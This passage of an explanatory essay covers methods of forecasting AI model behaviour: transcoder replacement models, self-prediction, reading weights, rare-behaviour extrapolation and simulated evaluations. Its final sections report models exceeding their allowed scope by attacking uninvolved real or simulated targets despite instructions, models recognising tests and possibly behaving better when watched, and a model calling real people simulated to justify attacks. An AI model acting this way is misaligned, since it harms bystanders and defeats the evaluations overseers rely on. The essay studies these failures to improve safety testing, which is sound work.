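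### Is a reliable pattern enough?

Li and colleagues defend their forecasts by appealing to instrumentalism, the view that science aims to predict what we observe and that its concepts are useful tools for doing so. Realists hold that good scientific concepts, such as quarks or gravity, describe things that exist and act on the world. An instrumentalist only needs the forecasts to be right about unseen strings, so she can use a hierarchical head to forecast the nesting rule without claiming that the head applies it.

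A realist can object that such a pattern does not show where it will stop working. The forecast from training settings had the best record, at 0.95, until the settings changed. Forecasts from internal patterns can fail in the same way. In the 18 models that judged new strings by their first bracket, whatever produced that rule had no visible effect on familiar strings. However long a forecaster studied the correlation between internal patterns and behaviour on familiar strings, she could not have learned from it that the first bracket would matter.

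An observer who knows the mechanism can tell when a correlation will fail. In the two-unit network, she can work out from the formula for the output that her rule, "h₁ above 1 means yes", fails exactly when h₂ is at least a third of h₁. There was no sign of this in her 200 successful runs.

Instrumentalists can fairly reply that nobody has such a formula for a large model in a usable form. Researchers usually have a partial mechanism that passed some tests on familiar inputs, and the correlation of 0.24 suggests that they may learn little from those tests about new inputs. A partial mechanism can also fail without warning. The realist's objection is therefore a reason to learn the conditions under which a mechanism operates, but it doesn't show that every causal account will forecast better than every correlation.

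Forecasters can also use experiments to look for a pattern's limits. Li and colleagues tested their method on unseen training settings, and the mathematical word problems exposed a limit of the trivia probe. They hope that such work will eventually give AI models something like engineering tolerances, which specify where an instrument may fail. Experiments can map the failures that someone thinks to test for, but they offer less protection against inputs that differ in ways nobody considered.

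Whether a correlation is good enough depends on how the forecast is used. A company that uses a probe to send each question to the cheapest suitable model can measure the probe's average error and correct the probe when performance drops. A low average error is less useful to a developer who wants to know whether a model will behave dangerously in a rare situation, because the pattern may not correlate with behaviour there.

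## Forecasts from simulations that stand in for the model

A forecaster who has neither an exact copy of the model nor a proof can run something else and assume that the model will behave the same way. People use the word "simulation" for very different substitutes of this kind. She might run a more readable version of the network, ask a language model what the network will do, extend a curve fitted to past outputs, or run the real model in an artificial situation. Each substitute leaves out or changes something that could affect the output, so the forecasts are weak.

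### Replacement models

The AI company Anthropic builds replacement models to make a network's calculations easier to read. Individual units in a language model are hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated concepts. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to do the job of the multi-layer perceptrons using units, called features, that people can often label. One feature, for example, is active when the text is in the middle of an acronym.

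At layer k, the transcoder calculates

- aₖ = JumpReLU(Eₖ·xₖ)
- ŷₖ = D₁ₖ·a₁ + D₂ₖ·a₂ + … + Dₖₖ·aₖ

Here xₖ is the list of activations at that layer, and E and D are grids of weights. JumpReLU sets a number to zero unless it exceeds a threshold, and aₖ lists how active each feature is. The result, ŷₖ, is an estimate of the real perceptron's output, yₖ. Training reduces the squared difference between the two and penalises active features. The largest transcoder for an 18-layer language model had 10 million features, of which only about a hundred were active at each token.

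The replacement model uses ŷₖ in place of yₖ at every layer and keeps the original attention. With the largest transcoder, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50 per cent of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues kept only prompts that the original completed correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence, so the rate for ordinary text is probably higher. But errors build up, because each layer receives activations that earlier errors have altered. If each token matched half the time and the errors were independent, a ten-token continuation would match about once in 1,000 attempts.

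Researchers can make the replacement model match the original's output exactly on a single prompt. They run the original on that prompt, record the error yₖ − ŷₖ at every layer and token, and add it back in the replacement. They also fix attention at its values from the original run. The interpretability company Goodfire explains in *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* that this "local" replacement model keeps the original perceptron outputs. The match is guaranteed, but it isn't a forecast, because researchers must run the original to calculate the errors.

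The two-unit network shows how little an error term explains. Suppose someone replaces the network with the formula 2·x₂ − x₁, which is exact when both units are active. At (1, 3) neither unit is active, so the network outputs 0, but the formula gives 5. Adding an error term of −5 corrects the formula at that input. If we keep that term and change the input to (1, 1.5), the network outputs 0.5 and answers "yes", while the corrected formula gives 2 − 5 = −3, which means "no". The uncorrected formula gives 2, so it would have correctly answered "yes".

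Ameisen and colleagues similarly compare their replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and diverges from it further away. They acknowledge that the replacement model could match the original model's outputs without sharing its mechanisms. To check the mechanisms, they change the activity of some features in the original and see whether it responds as the replacement model implies. It generally does, with some deviations.

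The method also doesn't explain why attention moves information from one token to another. The 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Tracing the active features shows separate paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to the answer, but almost none from "National". Ameisen and colleagues suspect that "National" matters mainly by directing attention. If so, a forecaster couldn't predict the effect of replacing that word from the traced paths.

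### Matching on familiar inputs

Researchers had seen simplified models fail to match the originals before replacement models existed. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained transformers on tasks that included balancing brackets and completing code. They then simplified the transformers' internal representations, for example by keeping only a few directions in the activations or grouping similar activations. The simplified versions imitated the originals better on familiar inputs than on new ones that tested whether a model had learned the general rule.

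The simplified version sometimes failed on new inputs where the original model applied the rule, and sometimes did better than the original. The second mismatch is just as misleading, because a forecaster would expect the original to succeed where it fails.

A simplification usually discards whatever matters least on the inputs used to design it, as when a constant replaced h₂ in the two-unit network. Rao's theorem implies that a sufficiently simplified model must be wrong somewhere, and Friedman and colleagues' results suggest that the errors are likely to be on unfamiliar inputs.

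A stand-in can also match the outputs while misrepresenting how the network produces them. *Cross Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a LessWrong post, describes an experiment on a small network whose calculation was known. The transcoder standing in for the network replaced a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts. Suppose a network first works out whether A and B are both true, then combines the result with C. A transcoder could predict the final answer directly from A, B and C. The two would agree on every ordinary input, but if someone changed the intermediate result inside the network, the network's answer could change in a way the transcoder doesn't predict.

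Common penalties on active features can encourage this rewriting. The post also offers preliminary evidence from real language models, where cross-layer and single-layer transcoders sometimes imply very different mechanisms for the same behaviour. This matters a lot to a developer who wants to predict the effect of changing a component, but less to someone who only wants to predict an unmodified model's next answer.

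### Asking a model to predict itself

A forecaster can also train a language model to predict a network's behaviour, instead of simplifying the network. *Looking Inward* (2024) tested whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model can. The researchers trained two models on examples of the first model's behaviour, then compared how well each predicted that behaviour. If both relied only on their training examples, neither should have a consistent advantage.

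For every model tested, self-prediction was more accurate (p < 0.01, meaning that such a gap would appear less than 1% of the time if there were no real difference). A more capable model might be a better forecaster, so the researchers trained each model in a pair, such as Llama 70B and GPT-4o, to predict the other.

*Looking Inward* interprets the advantage as a sign of introspection, meaning that a model has information about itself that other models lack. A more modest explanation is possible, since the same weights produce both a model's answer and its forecast, and the same habits may influence both without the model examining itself.

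The forecast is weak on either explanation, because a question about how a model would answer a prompt is a different input from the prompt itself.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) found a large gap between models' answers to questions and their behaviour. In July 2026, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with a cybersecurity test run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues later recreated the situation with simulated tools and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the target was a real, unconnected person. They then either let the model continue the task or asked it about the target.

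As the information accumulated, Mythos 5 more often answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the scope of the test. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every observed run, even with all 16 additions. With a further section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models in this experiment frequently attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they answered that an attack would do real harm.

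The size of the gap depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the target was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in three models. They didn't ask any model to forecast its own actions, so this was not a direct test of self-prediction. But a forecaster who expected the models to hold back, based on their answers, would often have been wrong.

### Reading the weights as text

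A language model can also read another network's weights. According to Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Takehi and colleagues reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could tell from a small network's weights which game it had learned to play. Astra had some help from the prompt, which explained what each input to the network represented.

Ahmed tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with less help. He gave it all of a small image classifier's roughly 125,000 weights as plain text, rounded to three decimal places. Claude had no tools and couldn't run the network. Rounding changed the networks' accuracy by at most 0.33 percentage points, so the text contained almost everything needed to work out the output for any picture.

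In some tests, Claude had to describe what each output stood for, which amounts to a forecast. If output 4 stands for frogs, the network should choose output 4 when given a picture of a frog.

Claude did some of the arithmetic well. It correctly estimated that one network had stopped training after about three updates. PyTorch, the software used for training, stores certain variances that start at 1 and by default keep 90 per cent of their old value at each update. After three updates, 0.9³ = 0.729 of the starting value is left, and the stored numbers were close to that. The inference is nearly a deduction, but it assumes the trainer kept the default setting.

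Claude was much less reliable about what the networks were for. The table shows its answers for one network design when Ahmed asked which image dataset the network had learned from.

| Training images | Claude's answer | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (a well-known set of animals and vehicles) | CIFAR-10 | 90% |
| CIFAR-10, with the outputs reordered | CIFAR-10 | 72% |
| CIFAR-10, with the weights scrambled | CIFAR-10 | 45% |
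| Japanese characters | MNIST (handwritten digits) | 80% |
| Fast food | CIFAR-10 | 45% |

Reordering the outputs changes their numbers but leaves the rest of the network unchanged. Claude correctly found the four vehicle outputs in their new positions. It then named them according to CIFAR-10's usual order, and all nine pairs of classes it interpreted were wrong. For example, it labelled the car and truck outputs as deer and horse. In another test, Claude correctly named all ten outputs of an unaltered network. Its mistakes on the reordered network suggest that those correct names came at least partly from memory.

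The result was no better for a satellite-image classifier that was 99.57 per cent accurate. Claude decided, with 70 per cent confidence, that the classifier recognised animal photographs. It correctly noticed that a dark green feature favoured output 4, but took this output to mean "frog" when it meant trees.

Claude had almost all the information needed for a strong prediction, but its forecasts didn't follow from that information. It worked out some facts from the weights and filled in the rest with guesses based on familiar collections of images.

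Ahmed ran most tests only once, and following 125,000 weights by hand in a single reply may be too much for any reader. He also never asked Claude to calculate the output for a particular input, which would have been the most direct test. So his results don't show that a language model can't derive a network's behaviour from its weights. He notes that specially trained models called Weight Oracles, which leave some operations to ordinary code, have simulated small transformers with up to 99 per cent accuracy. Such a system's forecast would be strong if it did every step of the arithmetic correctly, but 99 per cent accuracy on test cases doesn't establish that the next calculation is correct.

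### Extrapolating to rare outputs

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) tries to forecast behaviours that never appear in a developer's tests. It extrapolates from how likely different prompts are to produce a behaviour, and doesn't analyse the weights. The estimates of rare outputs described earlier do.

The method relies on each prompt's elicitation probability, the probability that the model will respond to it with the behaviour in question. Researchers can calculate this from the model's token probabilities even if the behaviour never occurs. The probability of a complete harmful answer is usually tiny, so part of the study used the probability of revealing keywords instead.

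Suppose, for example, that each prompt gets a score that rises with its elicitation probability. Of 1,000 test prompts, 100 score above 2, 10 score above 3, and 1 scores above 4. Each extra point divides the number by ten. If this pattern continues, one prompt in 100,000 will score above 6, so ten million prompts should include about 100 of them, although the 1,000 test prompts included none.

The paper's preferred approach, the Gumbel-tail method, comes from extreme-value theory, the statistics of unusually large or small values. For many kinds of data, the share of cases above a high threshold shrinks in a regular way as the threshold rises, as in the example. The paper compares the Gumbel-tail method with a log-normal method, which assumes that the logarithms of the values follow a bell curve. The far end of a bell curve shrinks faster and faster, so the log-normal method can underestimate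 how common extreme cases are.

The researchers tested the methods on thresholds so high that usually none of the test prompts would exceed them. They report that they could effectively forecast how often prompts would exceed these thresholds in every setting they tried. The log-normal method moderately underestimated how extreme the worst prompts would be, which made it severely underestimate the number of dangerous prompts. For example, if a forecaster expects one prompt in 100,000 to score above 5, when one in 100,000 actually scores above 6, her threshold is only one point too low. But if the share of prompts above a score falls tenfold with each extra point, she will expect only one in a million to score above 6, which is ten times too few.

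A good fit to the test results doesn't guarantee that the pattern will continue after release, because the prompts people send may differ from the test prompts, especially if some users are trying to cause harm. The forecaster also couldn't detect a planted password from the scores of ordinary prompts, however many scores they collected.

### A real model in an artificial world

Some forecasts run the actual model but simulate its situation, because the real situation is hard to test. It would be reckless to test whether an AI agent will attack a company by letting it attack a real one, so researchers put the agent in a simulated environment where its actions have no real effects. If every simulated tool result matched the real one token for token, the test would be an exact rerun. In practice the results differ, and the model may react to the differences.

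AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra before its public release show how much can depend on this. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) used roughly 100 scenarios based on recent incidents. In each one, the model had to solve a hard cybersecurity exercise with a stated target. Previous attempts had failed, and the model appeared to have internet access that nobody had meant to give it. Other language models generated all the tool results, so nothing reached a real network. The researchers recorded whether the model attacked software projects that were not part of the exercise.

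Astra carried out a complete attack of this kind in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Järviniemi and colleagues reported rates of 32 per cent for Astra and 7 per cent for Sol from the same evaluation. Mythos 5 had the highest rate, at 60 per cent.

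These rates don't mean that Astra will attack someone in 29 per cent of real sessions. For a model in public use,

P(attack) = sum over situations s of P(s) × P(attack | s)

The tests estimate the second factor for situations that AISI designed to bring out the behaviour, but not how often such situations occur. If one real session in 10,000 resembled these scenarios and attacks occurred at the same rate as in the tests, there would be about 29 attacks per million sessions.

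Even within the tests, small details made a large difference. In the ten scenarios where Astra had misbehaved most in early trials, it carried out complete attacks in 26 of 50 runs. When the researchers added a sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, this fell to 4 of 49. They had also switched off OpenAI's separate safeguards against such activity, which would probably have stopped much of it. But some runs ended with the model still stuck at an early stage, so longer runs might have produced more attacks.

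### When the model recognises the test

Souly and colleagues regard simulation awareness as the main possible limitation of their results. If a model concludes that its surroundings are fake, it may do things it would not do to real people, and the test will then overestimate the danger. In Järviniemi and colleagues' runs, 89 per cent of the time Astra's written reasoning included a statement that its tool results were fabricated.

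Some simple arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose a model makes such a statement in a share a of its runs, attacks at a rate r₁ in those runs, and attacks at a rate r₂ in the others. Then

overall rate = a·r₁ + (1 − a)·r₂

We know the overall rate and a, but not r₁ or r₂. Since r₁ and r₂ must both be between 0 and 100 per cent, we can still work out limits for r₂.

| Model | Overall attack rate | Runs stating that tool results were fabricated | Possible attack rate in the other runs |
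|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% | 0–100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% | 0–9% |
| Mythos 5 | 60% | under 10% | 56–67% |

We can't infer from these figures alone how Astra behaves when it doesn't call its tool results fake. It might attack in all of those runs or in none. Mythos 5 called its tool results fake in too few runs for them to account for its high attack rate. These limits depend on what the models write, and a model might detect a simulation without writing that it has.

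A model can also behave better than it would elsewhere because it realises that researchers are checking whether it acts as its developers intend, and the test will then underestimate the danger. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of such a test in only 2 per cent of runs. Newer Anthropic models raised it much more often, and they rarely or never completed an attack (1 per cent of runs for Opus 5 and none for Opus 5.5). Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell whether the newer models are safer or just better at recognising tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that a model with no observed failures may still be unreliable in other settings.

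Ignoring every run in which a model calls its surroundings fake would be a mistake, though, because models can believe this when it isn't true. In the July incident, Mythos 5 described the real people it was attacking as simulated. Astra sometimes relied on bad evidence too. It once claimed that a code was one character short of the required 64 and took this as a sign that the code was artificial, but the code had all 64. A model that mistakes real surroundings for fake ones after release may treat real people as it treated simulated ones.

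It is also unclear whether these statements cause the attacks. Souly and colleagues suggest that Astra may have presented its targets as simulated to justify an attack it would have carried out anyway. If so, making the simulation more realistic would change the model's stated reasons more than its behaviour, and the attack rate in the tests would be a better guide to similar real situations.
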